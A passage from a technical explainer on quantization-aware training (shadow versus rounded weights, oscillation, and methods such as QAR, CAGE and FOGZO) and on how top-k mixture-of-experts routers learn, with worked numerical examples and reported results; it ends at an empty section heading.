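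A smaller bias doesn't guarantee better results either. Gourevitch and colleagues used several estimators to steer a generative model while it was running. For Sudoku, they started with a model that solved about 1% of puzzles. The best of their own estimators raised this to 89%, the strongest older methods reached the mid-80s, and the plain STE was substantially behind. When they steered an image generator toward a text description, the plain STE performed about as well as their best estimators, while ReinMax, which is exact for a larger class of losses than the STE, did substantially worse.

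## Quantization-aware training and its two sets of weights

One step of quantization-aware training (QAT) goes back and forth between the full-precision shadow weights and the rounded deployed weights:

1. Round every shadow weight to get the deployed weights.
2. Run the network with the deployed weights and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to get the derivative of the loss with respect to each deployed weight.
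4. Subtract a small multiple of that derivative from the shadow weight.

Training uses the straight-through estimator (STE) between steps 3 and 4. The derivative is correct for the deployed weight, where training computes it, but training applies it to the shadow weight. Most updates are much smaller than the grid spacing and leave the deployed weight unchanged. They add up in the shadow weight until one carries it across a rounding boundary, and the deployed weight then jumps by a whole grid step.

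*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* notes that if training kept only the rounded weights, small updates would be lost. *CAGE* (Tabesh, Safaryan and colleagues, 2025) points out that plain gradient descent could equally well store the deployed weight and its rounding error, and carry the error into the next update. On this view, the shadow weight is the deployed weight plus the updates that have not yet taken effect.

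### A weight that never settles

Suppose weights round to whole numbers and the loss is (q − 0.4)², where q is the deployed weight. The loss is 0.16 at q = 0 and 0.36 at q = 1, so 0 is the better whole number. The derivative is −0.8 at 0 and 1.2 at 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, each training step raises the shadow weight by 0.008 if the deployed weight is 0 and lowers it by 0.012 if the deployed weight is 1.

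Starting from a shadow weight of 0.25, the first 31 updates don't change what the network computes. The 32nd raises the shadow weight to 0.506, and the deployed weight changes from 0 to 1. The shadow weight then repeats the cycle 0.506, 0.494, 0.502, 0.490, 0.498, so the deployed weight is 0 for 60% of the steps and 1 for 40%.

The rounded weight averages 0.4, which would be the ideal value if the grid allowed it. But its average loss is 0.24, and stopping training at an arbitrary step leaves a 40% chance of deploying 1, the worse integer. Ordinary training would have settled at 0.4, and rounding at the end would have given 0.

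Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, analyzed a regression problem of this kind and found that a lower learning rate makes the shadow weight's swings smaller but no less frequent. They also found that in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, with 3-bit weights, a large fraction of one layer's shadow weights lay right at the rounding boundaries after training had apparently converged.

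The oscillation did damage in two ways. First, batch normalization layers rescale their inputs using running averages collected during training, and these averages were wrong because the deployed weights kept jumping. Recomputing them after training raised accuracy from 64.97% to 69.50%. Second, the final weights were a somewhat arbitrary choice among the states the network had been oscillating between. Nagel and colleagues redrew the oscillating weights at random, in proportion to the time each had spent at its two values. The average training loss was about the same as the final model's (1.355 against 1.357). Choosing the values by optimization lowered the loss to 1.307.

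### Why training with rounded weights helps

With one weight, QAT did worse than plain rounding. It has an advantage when several weights affect the loss together. Suppose the loss is (q₁ + q₂ − 0.8)². Ordinary training can stop at 0.45 and 0.35, where the unrounded loss and its gradient are both 0, so further full-precision training would not change the weights. Both weights round to 0, which gives a deployed loss of 0.64, although 1 and 0 would give 0.04.

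QAT computes the gradient at the rounded pair (0, 0), where it is −1.6 for each weight. At a learning rate of 0.01, both shadow weights rise by 0.016 per step, and after four steps the larger one reaches 0.514 and rounds to 1. That weight then oscillates, but the deployed pair is (1, 0) in four steps out of five. The loss of the unrounded pair rises from 0 to about 0.01, which is small compared with the improvement in the deployed pair.

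Most explanations of QAT do not allow for this. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shadow Weights*, sort them into three groups.

*Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (Li, Ma and Cui, 2026) describes the pretrained weights as lying on the flat floor of a valley. If the grid is about as coarse as the floor is wide, rounded weights can land on the valley's steep wall even when other grid points nearby lie on the floor. Methods that round after training can't detect the wall, because they choose grid points by the curvature at the trained weights, which is almost zero on the floor. QAT measures its gradient on the wall, where it points back toward the floor. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the deployed weights return to the floor in a finite number of steps. This account predicts that the deployed loss and the shadow loss end up low and close to each other. A related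 version treats rounding as noise and predicts that the shadow weights move to flatter regions.

**Regularization toward the grid.** Here QAT minimizes the shadow loss plus a penalty for distance from the grid, so the shadow loss should stay low while the rounding error shrinks.

**Robustness from oscillation.** Wenshøj and colleagues argued in 2025 that part of the straight-through update pushes shadow weights toward the boundaries between grid values. A network trained while its rounded weights keep flipping should become robust to rounding. If so, shadow weights should pile up near the boundaries, and adding a suitable penalty to the shadow loss should give the same benefit.

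Xu and colleagues tested the common assumption that QAT finds good shadow weights that still work well after rounding. They trained the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B for 8,000 steps from its pretrained weights, then evaluated both the shadow weights and the rounded weights on held-out web text.

| Grid | Shadow loss, start to end | Deployed loss, start to end |
|---|---|---|
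| 2 bits | 2.99 → 26.68 | 16.75 → 5.92 |
| 4 bits | 2.99 → 3.47 | 3.68 → 3.23 |

A model that guessed uniformly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12. Training at 2 bits therefore turned a working shadow model into one far worse than uniform guessing, while the deployed model improved. At the end of training, the loss surface was flatter around the deployed weights than around the shadow weights, the opposite of what the noise version of the flat-basin account predicts.

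An explanation that needs a low shadow loss can't account for the 2-bit run, but that run is an extreme case. The grid has only three values per weight, and the largest weight in each output channel sets the spacing. The paper fits a normal distribution to the pretrained weights with a standard deviation a quarter of that spacing, so about 95% of them round to 0 at the start. Li and colleagues' proof assumes that good grid points exist near the pretrained weights, and here there may be none. (Li, Ma and Cui also co-wrote the later paper, so they are partly revising their own account.) In the less extreme 4-bit run, the two losses stay fairly close, as one would expect in a basin, but the deployed model still finished better than the shadow model it came from.

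Tabesh and colleagues tracked the rounding error during ordinary QAT of a 50-million-parameter model and found that it grew as training continued, which is another problem for the grid-regularization account. The oscillation account better fits the positions of the shadow weights, since Xu and colleagues saw signs of a mild pile-up near the boundaries at 4 and 8 bits. Their evidence does not show that the pile-up makes QAT work.

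### How often deployed weights change

Xu and colleagues propose to ignore the shadow loss and follow the deployed weights. These change only when a shadow weight crosses a boundary, and an update can cause a crossing only if the shadow weight is already within one update's length of the boundary. If shadow weights are spread evenly over the cells between boundaries, the chance of this is a simple ratio, which the paper calls the crossing law:

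```
crossing probability = learning rate × |update direction| / grid spacing
```

In the example with loss (q − 0.4)², the upward update is 0.008 and the spacing is 1. If a thousand such weights were spread evenly over their cells, about eight would cross into the next cell at each step.

The even spread is plausible on fine grids, because cutting a bell curve into many narrow cells and stacking the pieces gives a nearly flat distribution. The pretrained Qwen weights fit this well at 3, 4 and 8 bits. On the 2-bit grid, only the cell around 0 has a boundary on both sides. The weights bunch in the middle of that cell, so fewer cross a boundary than the law predicts. During training, the ratio of actual to predicted crossings stayed below 1 at 2 bits and near or modestly above 1 at 4 and 8 bits.

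These ratios come from runs with 32-bit shadow weights. With 16-bit shadow weights, crossings could almost stop late in training because the updates had become smaller than half the gap between neighboring 16-bit numbers. Adding them left the shadow weights unchanged, which is the problem that keeping a full-precision copy is meant to prevent.

The crossing law leads to a bound on the deployed loss. A crossing moves the deployed weight by the full grid spacing s, whatever the learning rate. If the slope of the loss at the deployed weight is g and the curvature is at most L, a crossing in the downhill direction changes the loss by at most −|g|s + Ls²/2. Multiplying by the crossing probability and adding up over the weights gives, for plain gradient descent with learning rate η,

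```
expected change in deployed loss ≤ −η Σ |g| · ( |g| − L·s/2 )
```

A weight is guaranteed to help lower the loss only if its slope exceeds Ls/2. In ordinary gradient descent, the curvature penalty shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so a small enough step always lowers the loss. With quantized weights, the gain from the slope and the curvature penalty both shrink in proportion to the learning rate, because a lower rate makes jumps rarer but not smaller.

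For the loss (q − 0.4)², L is 2 and the threshold is 1. QAT jumps from q = 1 to 0 and also from 0 to 1. The first jump lowers the loss by 0.2, and the slope at q = 1 has magnitude 1.2, which is above the threshold. The second jump raises the loss by 0.2, and the slope at q = 0 has magnitude 0.8, which is below it.

The bound gives a sufficient condition for progress, but nobody knows L precisely for a real language model. The bound also treats the position of a shadow weight as random, which fails for a weight that hovers at a boundary. For such weights, Xu and colleagues instead use the fact that upward and downward movements must cancel, which makes the time spent at each grid value inversely proportional to the slope there. Slopes of 0.8 and 1.2 give the 60/40 split. In their own example, the slopes are 0.05 and 1, and the weight spends about 95% of its time at the better value. For squared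 losses like these, the share of time spent at the worse value is largest when the ideal value lies near the midpoint between two grid points, where the two are almost equally good. Oscillation raises the average loss most when the ideal value lies a quarter of the way from one grid point to the next.

### Training without shadow weights

If only crossings matter, training could sample them directly and discard the shadow weights. Xu and colleagues do this with Quantization with Amplified Routing (QAR). QAR stores each weight as an integer code, computes the gradient at the deployed weights, and moves each weight one grid step downhill with a probability equal to the crossing law times an amplification factor. Within each group of weights that share a scale, the factor is |g|^γ divided by the group's average of |g|^γ, which raises the probability for weights with strong gradients and lowers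 it for those with weak ones. When γ = 0, the factor is always 1, and QAR with plain gradient descent matches an existing method based on random rounding.

Under QAR with γ = 0 and the loss (q − 0.4)², the weight leaves 0 with probability 0.008 per step and leaves 1 with probability 0.012. It again spends 60% of its time at 0 and 40% at 1, but now stays at 0 for about 125 steps at a time and at 1 for about 83. If the weight belongs to a large group whose average stays constant, amplification with γ = 2 raises the ratio of the two exit probabilities to 1.5³ and the share of time at 0 to about 77%. With γ = 16, that share is about 99.9%.

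The best values of γ for Qwen were 16, 2 and 0 at 2, 4 and 8 bits. For Llama-3.2-3B, which is about six times as large, Xu and colleagues used 8, 1 and 0. The table shows Qwen's loss averaged over three runs and Llama's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from one run, and lower is better for both.

| Grid | Qwen loss, QAT | Qwen loss, QAR | Llama perplexity, QAT | Llama perplexity, QAR | Peak memory saved by QAR, Llama |
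|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 5.943 | 5.753 | 358.9 | 201.9 | 26.3% |
| 4 bits | 3.227 | 3.278 | 14.15 | 14.41 | 22.5% |
| 8 bits | 2.974 | 2.974 | 11.09 | 11.06 | 14.9% |

QAR clearly beats QAT only at 2 bits, where neither model is very useful. The 2-bit Llama models scored 0.00% and 0.08% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Xu and colleagues warn that the 2-bit results compare optimization on a very coarse grid and are not deployment results. At 4 bits, QAT is slightly ahead on both models, so QAR's practical advantage is that it saves memory at nearly equal quality. *ECO* (2026) presents another method that trains without the full-precision copy, by feeding the rounding error back through the optimizer's momentum.

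### Custom derivatives and corrections

Most attempts to improve QAT have kept the shadow weights and changed the surrogate derivative, usually to follow the rounding staircase more closely than the STE's constant 1. Schoenbauer and colleagues proved that this makes little difference once the learning rate and the initial weights are adjusted. A deployed weight changes only when its shadow weight moves into another cell, and the surrogate affects only how fast the shadow weight crosses its current one. If the derivative is about 0.5 over half of the cell and about 2 over the other half, a steady gradient takes the weight across in 1.25 times as many steps as the STE would need. An STE with 0.8 times the learning rate takes just as long. The initial weights must also be adjusted because they usually start partway through a cell. If each is moved to the point from which the STE reaches the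 boundary in the same number of steps as the surrogate would have, the deployed weights change at the same steps under both methods.

The theorem for plain gradient descent requires a small learning rate and a surrogate derivative that is positive, bounded, smooth and the same shape in every cell. It covers rounded weights but not rounded activations. With Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, no adjustment is necessary. Many published surrogates fall to zero somewhere, so they are not always positive as the theorem requires, but Schoenbauer and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds.

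They tested the claim with 2-bit weights and a surrogate built from tanh curves. In a small digit classifier trained with plain gradient descent, 98.3% of the deployed weights were identical to those from the adjusted STE. In ResNet50, a much larger image classifier, only 68.9% were identical, although validation accuracy was similar (69.8% with the STE, 68.8% with the surrogate). Leaving out the adjustment lowered the agreement only slightly, to 67.5%. For comparison, keeping the surrogate and raising the learning rate by 1% left 75.6% of the deployed weights the same, so even a trivial change in the training setup can alter about a quarter of them. This matters to anyone who wants to explain a particular weight. The ResNet50 results are better evidence that the two methods produce equally good models than that they produce the same weights.

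Better corrections require information that the surrogate lacks. **FOGZO**, the method in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, gets it by measuring the loss directly. It mixes a little random noise into the STE's direction, moves the shadow weights a short way forward and backward along the combined direction, and runs the rounded network at both points. The difference between the two losses determines the size and sign of the update. This adds two forward passes to each step.

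In the (q − 0.4)² example, FOGZO's recommended distance is about 0.29, so from a shadow weight of 0.5 it compares 0.79, which rounds to 1, with 0.21, which rounds to 0. Because 0 gives the lower loss, FOGZO lowers the weight until both points round to 0. The result is not this clean in a large network, because one comparison covers millions of weights at once and mostly rescales the STE's whole direction.

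FOGZO's gains depend on the baseline. With a simple 2-bit quantizer whose scale was fixed and shared by all layers, it raised the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, a small image model, from 62.7% to 70.1%. With learned scales, the same model's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 72.9%, and ResNet-18's accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset fell from 66.5% to 66.1%. FOGZO lowered the perplexity of the largest language model tested, which had 300 million parameters and 2-bit weights and activations, from 22.90 to 22.72. FOGZO is slower per step than the STE, so the fairest test gives both the same training time. In a 3.7-hour run, using FOGZO for only the last 30% gave a perplexity of 37.93, against 38.25 for the STE, which trained on more data in that time.

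Tan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost*, dropped the straight-through estimator and estimated gradients from forward passes alone. They still kept a full-precision copy of the weights. Without it, rounding erased small test changes to the weights, and large ones made training unstable.

**CAGE**, the method of Tabesh and colleagues, moves the shadow weight toward its deployed value after each ordinary update, by an amount proportional to the rounding error, with a strength λ. This correction starts only in the last 5% to 20% of training and grows gradually.

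The (q − 0.4)² example shows why the timing and strength of the pull matter. If λ is 2, a shadow weight just above 0.5 is still pushed downward overall, crosses to the better integer and settles at 0.4, so the deployed weight stays at 0. If λ is 5, the pull keeps the deployed weight at whichever integer the shadow weight is closer to, even if that integer is 1. These values of λ apply to plain gradient descent on this loss and do not carry over to real models. Tabesh and colleagues report that starting the pull too early can over-constrain training.

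In language models with 800 million parameters, trained from scratch with 4-bit weights and activations, CAGE reached a perplexity of 12.18, compared with 12.48 for QuEST, a strong recent QAT method. A 16-bit model reached 11.70, so CAGE removed a little over a third of the remaining gap. In fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B in a 4-bit format, CAGE roughly halved the accuracy lost to quantization. For a given model size in bytes, 3-bit models trained with CAGE had a lower loss than 4-bit models trained with QuEST. The extra time per step was too small to measure reliably. These experiments support CAGE better than its convergence proof does, because the proof assumes a quantizer without jumps and gradients taken at the shadow weights, and the implementation has neither.

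Other remedies act on oscillation directly. Nagel and colleagues froze weights that flipped too often, which raised the accuracy of the 3-bit MobileNetV2 from 69.50% to 70.33%. Engineers must tune the freezing threshold, since freezing too many weights too early lowers accuracy. Yang and Aamodt (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, found that shadow weights piled up at the boundaries with three leading quantizers, and that momentum did not prevent this. After every update, they reshape each layer's shadow weights into an exact bell curve while keeping their order, which spreads out the pile-ups. This lowered perplexity by 2.5 points on average, added about 4% to training time, and required no tuning.

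### Two models from one training run

A QAT checkpoint normally stores the shadow weights. A researcher who loads it without the rounding step gets a working program, but that program is the shadow model, which no user will run and whose loss was never measured during training. In the 2-bit Qwen run, the mistake would be obvious because the shadow model produces nonsense. In the 4-bit run, the shadow model has a loss of 3.47, compared with 3.23 for the deployed model, so it looks like an ordinary language model and the researcher would have no sign that it is the wrong one.

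The two sets of weights can also have different gradients. Xu and colleagues found that gradients at the deployed weights shrank during training, most clearly at 2 bits, while gradients at the shadow weights could remain much larger. An attribution computed on the shadow model may therefore reflect sensitivities that the deployed model does not have.

Most published comparisons of behavior, as opposed to loss, concern post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model without further training. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal behavior. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that accuracy usually stayed within 1% after quantization, yet many answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. For Llama2-70b at 4 bits, 3% to 8% of answers flipped. In *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), the answers of the original and quantized models began to diverge at around 4 bits,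 before accuracy dropped much. Some of these changes are to be expected, because rounding can change the answer when a model scores two answers almost equally. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit rounding did the most harm on examples where the full-precision model was already unsure.

The differences that rounding introduces can also be largest in the behavior that researchers most want to study in the 16-bit model, such as self-correction. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives a 16-bit model and its 3-bit version the same preceding text on mathematics problems and measures how much their predictions for the next token differ. The predictions differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where a chain of reasoning may change direction.

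These figures do not transfer directly to QAT. Post-training quantization approximates a full-precision model that training has already optimized, whereas QAT optimizes the rounded model itself, and the shadow weights can drift as far as the updates take them. *UniCompress* (2026) compares predictions with and without rounding during QAT of a 2-bit vision-language model. It switches the rounding off while keeping the same shadow weights, measures how far the predictions diverge at each position, and gives the positions with the largest divergence more weight in training.

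Researchers could use the same switch to check an explanation. If they intervene on an internal feature in the shadow model and it seems to control refusals, for example, they can turn the rounding back on, repeat the intervention on the same prompts, and see whether the refusals still change.

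## What a top-k router learns from and what it never sees

Because ordinary training drops the selection term from the derivative, a top-k router learns only through the gate weights of the experts that ran, a set called the token's executed route. For one token, let s_j be the raw score of expert j, E_j its output, g_j its gate weight, and h the layer's output. If the gate weights are a softmax over the scores of the selected experts, the chain rule gives

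```
derivative of the loss with respect to s_j
   = g_j × (loss gradient at h) · (E_j − h)    if expert j ran
   = 0                                         if it did not
```

Because the gate weights sum to 1, raising s_j increases g_j and shrinks the other gate weights in proportion. This moves h toward E_j at the rate g_j, and the dot product of that movement with the loss gradient gives the change in the loss. If moving toward expert j's output would lower the loss, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises s_j. The formula therefore compares each selected expert's output with the weighted average of the selected experts' outputs. It can't include experts that did not run, because the layer never computed their outputs. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Router Drift Control* both derive this formula.

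DeepSeek-V3 instead computes its gate weights by passing each raw score through a sigmoid and dividing the result by the sum over the selected experts (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The derivative is then the same formula multiplied by 1 minus the sigmoid of s_j, and it is still zero for experts that did not run.

An expert's own parameters likewise get a gradient only from the tokens on which it ran, and that gradient is scaled by g_j. The expected number of updates to an expert is therefore proportional to how often the router selects it, as *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* points out. Yet rarely selected experts still matter. In that paper's pruning experiments, keeping only the top 75% of experts lowered performance by more than 10%.

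### A helpful expert with no gradient

Suppose three experts have scores 2, 1 and 0.9 for some token and would output 1, 2 and 6. The target is 5, the loss is the squared error, and k is 2. The router selects experts 1 and 2, which is the worst of the three possible pairs.

| Route | Gate weights | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 (executed) | 0.73, 0.27 | 1.27 | 13.9 |
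| Experts 1 and 3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 2.25 | 7.6 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.52, 0.48 | 3.90 | 1.2 |

The derivatives for the three scores are 1.47, −1.47 and 0. Gradient descent lowers expert 1's score and raises expert 2's, which is sensible because expert 2's output is closer to the target. Expert 3's score stays at 0.9, although replacing expert 1 with expert 3 would remove more than 90% of the error.

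Expert 3 can still be selected if another expert's score falls below its own. If the scores can change and the learning rate is 0.1, the score of expert 1 drops below 0.9 at the seventh update. Expert 3 replaces it, and the error falls from 10.7 to 4.3. Expert 3 then receives a gradient like any other selected expert, but its output did not affect its selection. If it had output −6 instead of 6, the same seven updates would have led to its selection, and the error would have risen to 23.4.

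A score may not fall far enough. If experts 1 and 2 both output 1, shifting weight between them doesn't change the layer's output, and all three derivatives are zero. The error then stays at 16 unless something else changes, even though using experts 2 and 3 would reduce it to 2.6.

In a real network, training on other tokens can also change an expert's score. The score is normally the dot product of the token's internal representation and a weight vector that the expert uses for every token. *Router Drift Control* notes that an expert that does not run on one token may receive gradients from others. Suppose expert 3 runs on a different token, where the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is −1. If the dot product of the two tokens' representations is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the update raises expert 3's score on the original token by 0.05. The router can generalize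 in this way from tokens on which an expert ran to tokens on which it did not. This works if tokens with similar representations need the same experts.

Training also changes the experts. In the example, the derivatives for the outputs of experts 1 and 2 are about −5.5 and −2.0, so training raises both outputs toward the target and may remove the error without ever running expert 3. Much of MoE training improves the executed route rather than finding a better one, which is one reason a model can be good even when its router has so little information.

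### Routing to a single expert

With k = 1, the formula gives zero for every expert, because the layer's output equals the selected expert's output and E_j − h vanishes. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains the problem in terms of the gate weight, which has no gradient because the softmax of a single number is always 1. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) therefore applies the softmax after selection in its models with k > 1, but before selection in its model with k = 1. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026), whose method must apply its single expert at full strength, trains the router with the STE instead.

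*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) also takes the softmax over all experts before selecting one. The selected expert's gate weight is then below 1 and depends on every score, so the router has a gradient. In the three-expert example, expert 1 runs with a gate weight of 0.59 and the layer outputs 0.59. The derivatives for the three scores are −2.14, 1.12 and 1.02, so training raises expert 1's score and lowers the other two.

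This is the wrong direction in the long run, because at full weight expert 1 would miss the target by 4 and expert 3 by only 1. But the output is currently too low, and a larger gate weight for expert 1 raises it. The gradient indicates whether the selected expert should count for more or less, without comparing it with another expert.

Fedus and colleagues found that a router can learn while sending each token to only one expert, although Shazeer and others had conjectured in 2017 that it needs at least two to compare. They trained models with 128 experts per layer for 100,000 steps and capped the number of tokens each expert could take. With the tightest cap, routing to one expert gave a log perplexity of 1.561, against 1.572 for routing to two (lower is better), and reached a fixed quality threshold in 62.8 hours instead of 80.1. With the loosest cap, routing to two was slightly better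 after the same number of steps, at 1.547 against 1.554.

Some models with larger k also take the softmax over all experts first and do not rescale the selected gate weights. An unselected expert's score then affects the output, because raising it shrinks the gate weights of the experts that ran. *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes the sparse gradient with a mask that is 1 for experts that ran and 0 for the rest. The mask removes the unselected experts' outputs, but their scores remain in the softmax. *VER* (2025), which trains routers for robot control, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to an unselected expert's score as −p_j times the dot product of the loss gradient and the layer's output h, where p_j is that expert's softmax probability.

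For expert 3 in the example with k = 2, this derivative is 1.59, so training lowers the score of the expert that would have helped most. The score falls because the layer's output is already too small, and giving probability to an expert that does not run shrinks it further. The update would be the same whether expert 3's output would have been −6 or 600. *VER* calls such updates weak and indirect. They are usually smaller than in this example, because an unselected expert has a much lower softmax probability when there are many experts.

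*Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* found little difference between applying the softmax before or after the selection with standard experts, but applying it after worked significantly better with many small experts.

*VER* also shows how an early choice can become permanent. Its small router sits below a large policy network that starts from random weights. The router adapts faster than the policy network, so it can settle on a set of experts before the policy network produces meaningful gradients. Across ten random seeds on a task with a simulated robot hand, the router's choices depended strongly on the seed, and in some runs they stopped changing after about ten epochs. Starting with all experts active and gradually reducing their number made the choices more consistent. In a three-seed test, this change raised the success rate from 77.3% to 81.3% and reduced the spread between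 seeds from 8.3 points to 2.3.

### Load balancing spreads tokens without comparing experts

MoE training usually includes a mechanism that pushes the router to use all its experts. Without one, the router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the others poorly trained and the hardware unevenly loaded. The mechanism changes the scores of experts that did not run, but these changes are not based on what those experts would have output.

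The loss that Fedus and colleagues use adds up f_i × P_i over the experts and multiplies the sum by the number of experts and a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. Here f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and P_i is its average softmax probability. The fraction f_i has no useful derivative, so training treats it as a constant and the gradient flows through P_i. On a single token, the derivative for score s_i is proportional to

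```
p_i × ( f_i − Σ_j p_j·f_j )
```

The sum is the average load of the experts, weighted by their probabilities on this token. Training lowers the scores of experts whose load is above this average and raises the scores of the others.

Suppose that across a batch, experts 1 and 2 each fill 45% of the slots and expert 3 fills 10%. For the example token, the expression is then about 0.040, 0.015 and −0.055, so the score of expert 3 rises. This is the right direction, but the calculation uses only loads and probabilities, so an expert that would have made the token's error much worse would get the same increase.

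DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on the bias that it adds to the scores for selection only, a method from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. After each training step, an expert that received more tokens than average has its bias lowered by a fixed amount, and one that received fewer has it raised. The aim is to balance the load without a second loss whose gradients compete with the main one. In models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50 and from 7.97 to 7.92 compared with a balancing loss. The busiest expert's excess over the average load fell from 72% and 52% to 4% in both. (DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a balancing loss with a very small weight, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.)

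In the three-expert example, suppose expert 2 is overloaded, expert 3 is underloaded, and each expert's bias changes by 0.001 per step, the rate that Wang and colleagues recommend. Expert 2's bias falls and expert 3's rises, so the gap of 0.1 between their scores closes after about 50 steps. Expert 3 then replaces expert 2, and the error falls from 13.9 to 7.6. If expert 3 had output −6, the same bias updates would have made the same replacement and raised the error to 33.

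At extreme sparsity, the bias can override the router. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 96 experts per layer, one of which runs for each token. When its developers tried the bias method, the biases in the lower layers grew so large that the router's own scores no longer affected the selection. The expert with the largest bias at each step took most of the tokens. After 2,000 steps, the busiest expert received nearly 40 times an equal share and the least busy one received none, so the method made the imbalance worse.

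Yoon and colleagues call a balancing method "aggregate" if it depends only on scores, probabilities and load statistics, and not on the experts' outputs or the loss another route would have produced. They show that the standard balancing losses and the bias update are all aggregate. They accept that balancing helps indirectly, since an expert that runs more often receives ordinary gradients more often. But for a given token, neither the main loss nor the balancing method evaluates a route of the same size that did not run. They call this gap the **counterfactual blind spot**.

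A layer that selects 8 of 128 experts can route each token in about 1.4 trillion ways, and training measures the loss for only one of them.

### Running the routes that the router rejected

After a model is trained, researchers can run some of the alternatives and compare them. Yoon and colleagues did this for four MoE language models. They had each model attempt problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and went through those solutions token by token.

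At a given token and layer, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores, added random noise to the scores and selected the top k. Repeating this 32 times gave 32 alternative routes, each with the same number of experts as the standard one. For each route, they recomputed the gate weights, ran the rest of the model unchanged, and recorded the probability of the correct solution's next token.

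They sorted tokens by the average probability under the alternative routes. A token is *confident* if this average is above 90%, *ambiguous* if it is between 50% and 90%, and *fragile* if it is 50% or lower. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, the results at the final MoE layer were:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
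| Standard route is the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard route is in the top 10 | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Probability of the next token, standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of the next token, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The choice of route hardly matters on confident tokens, but on fragile tokens the best of the sampled routes raised the probability of the correct continuation by 20.4 points. On those tokens, the standard route was the best one only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for a route picked at random from the 33.

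The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in earlier layers of the same model, at 11.4 points in the first MoE layer and 12.8 in a middle one. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a poor choice in the final layer does more harm because no later layer can correct it. The pattern also held on other tests, where the gap on fragile tokens was 19.4 points for AIME and 19.0 for HMMT (both mathematics competitions) and 21.2 for GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The AIME and HMMT figures come from only ten solutions each.

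The other models showed similar gaps at their final layers on MATH, but the rankings varied considerably:

| Model | Experts selected | Standard route best, confident tokens | Standard route best, fragile tokens | Gap on fragile tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 51.9% | 0.8% | 20.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 13.9% | 1.8% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64, plus 2 always active | 4.6% | 0.6% | 24.9 points |
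| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 43.0% | 6.4% | 20.8 points |

On fragile tokens, OLMoE's standard route was the best about twice as often as a random pick would be, and it was in the top ten 59% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Its router therefore has some useful information about hard tokens.

### Retraining only the router

A gap like this could mean the router chose badly or the token was hard to predict. To separate the two, Yoon and colleagues retrained the final layer's router and froze everything else. For each token whose probability under the current route is below about 90%, their method, Expert Preference Optimization (EPO), samples alternative routes, runs them, and picks the one with the lowest loss. If that route beats the current one, EPO updates the router to prefer it, in proportion to the difference in loss.

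In the three-expert example, EPO would compare the executed route of experts 1 and 2 with the better route of experts 2 and 3. Expert 2 is in both routes, so it cancels out, and the update raises expert 3's score and lowers expert 1's. With EPO's usual settings and squared error as the loss, the first derivative with respect to expert 3's score is about −0.64, compared with 0 in ordinary training.

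The update used about 2,200 correct MATH solutions for each of two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and changed less than 0.001% of the parameters. Yoon and colleagues then tested the models with ordinary top-k routing and no search over routes, on 60 AIME and 30 HMMT problems with 160 attempts at each. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. The updated models scored slightly higher than the originals at most values of K, and the 95% confidence bands did not overlap for part of the range. The researchers call this a "minimal existence check" and do not present EPO as a practical way to improve routing.

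Those bands account for the randomness of the attempts, but not for the choice of problems or the randomness of the training run. The test used 90 problems and one training seed, so the bands can't show that the gain would carry over to other problems. The baseline is also the original router, so further training on correct solutions might have produced some of the gain even without route preferences.

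The effect on the routes was modest. On the original model's solutions, the EPO router chose the best of the sampled routes on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% but still below the 3% that a random pick would achieve. The fragile gap grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points, but the bins are hard to compare before and after because some tokens had moved into easier ones. Averaging over all bins avoids this problem, and the reported figures imply that the probability of the next token rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%.

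### How much the blind spot explains

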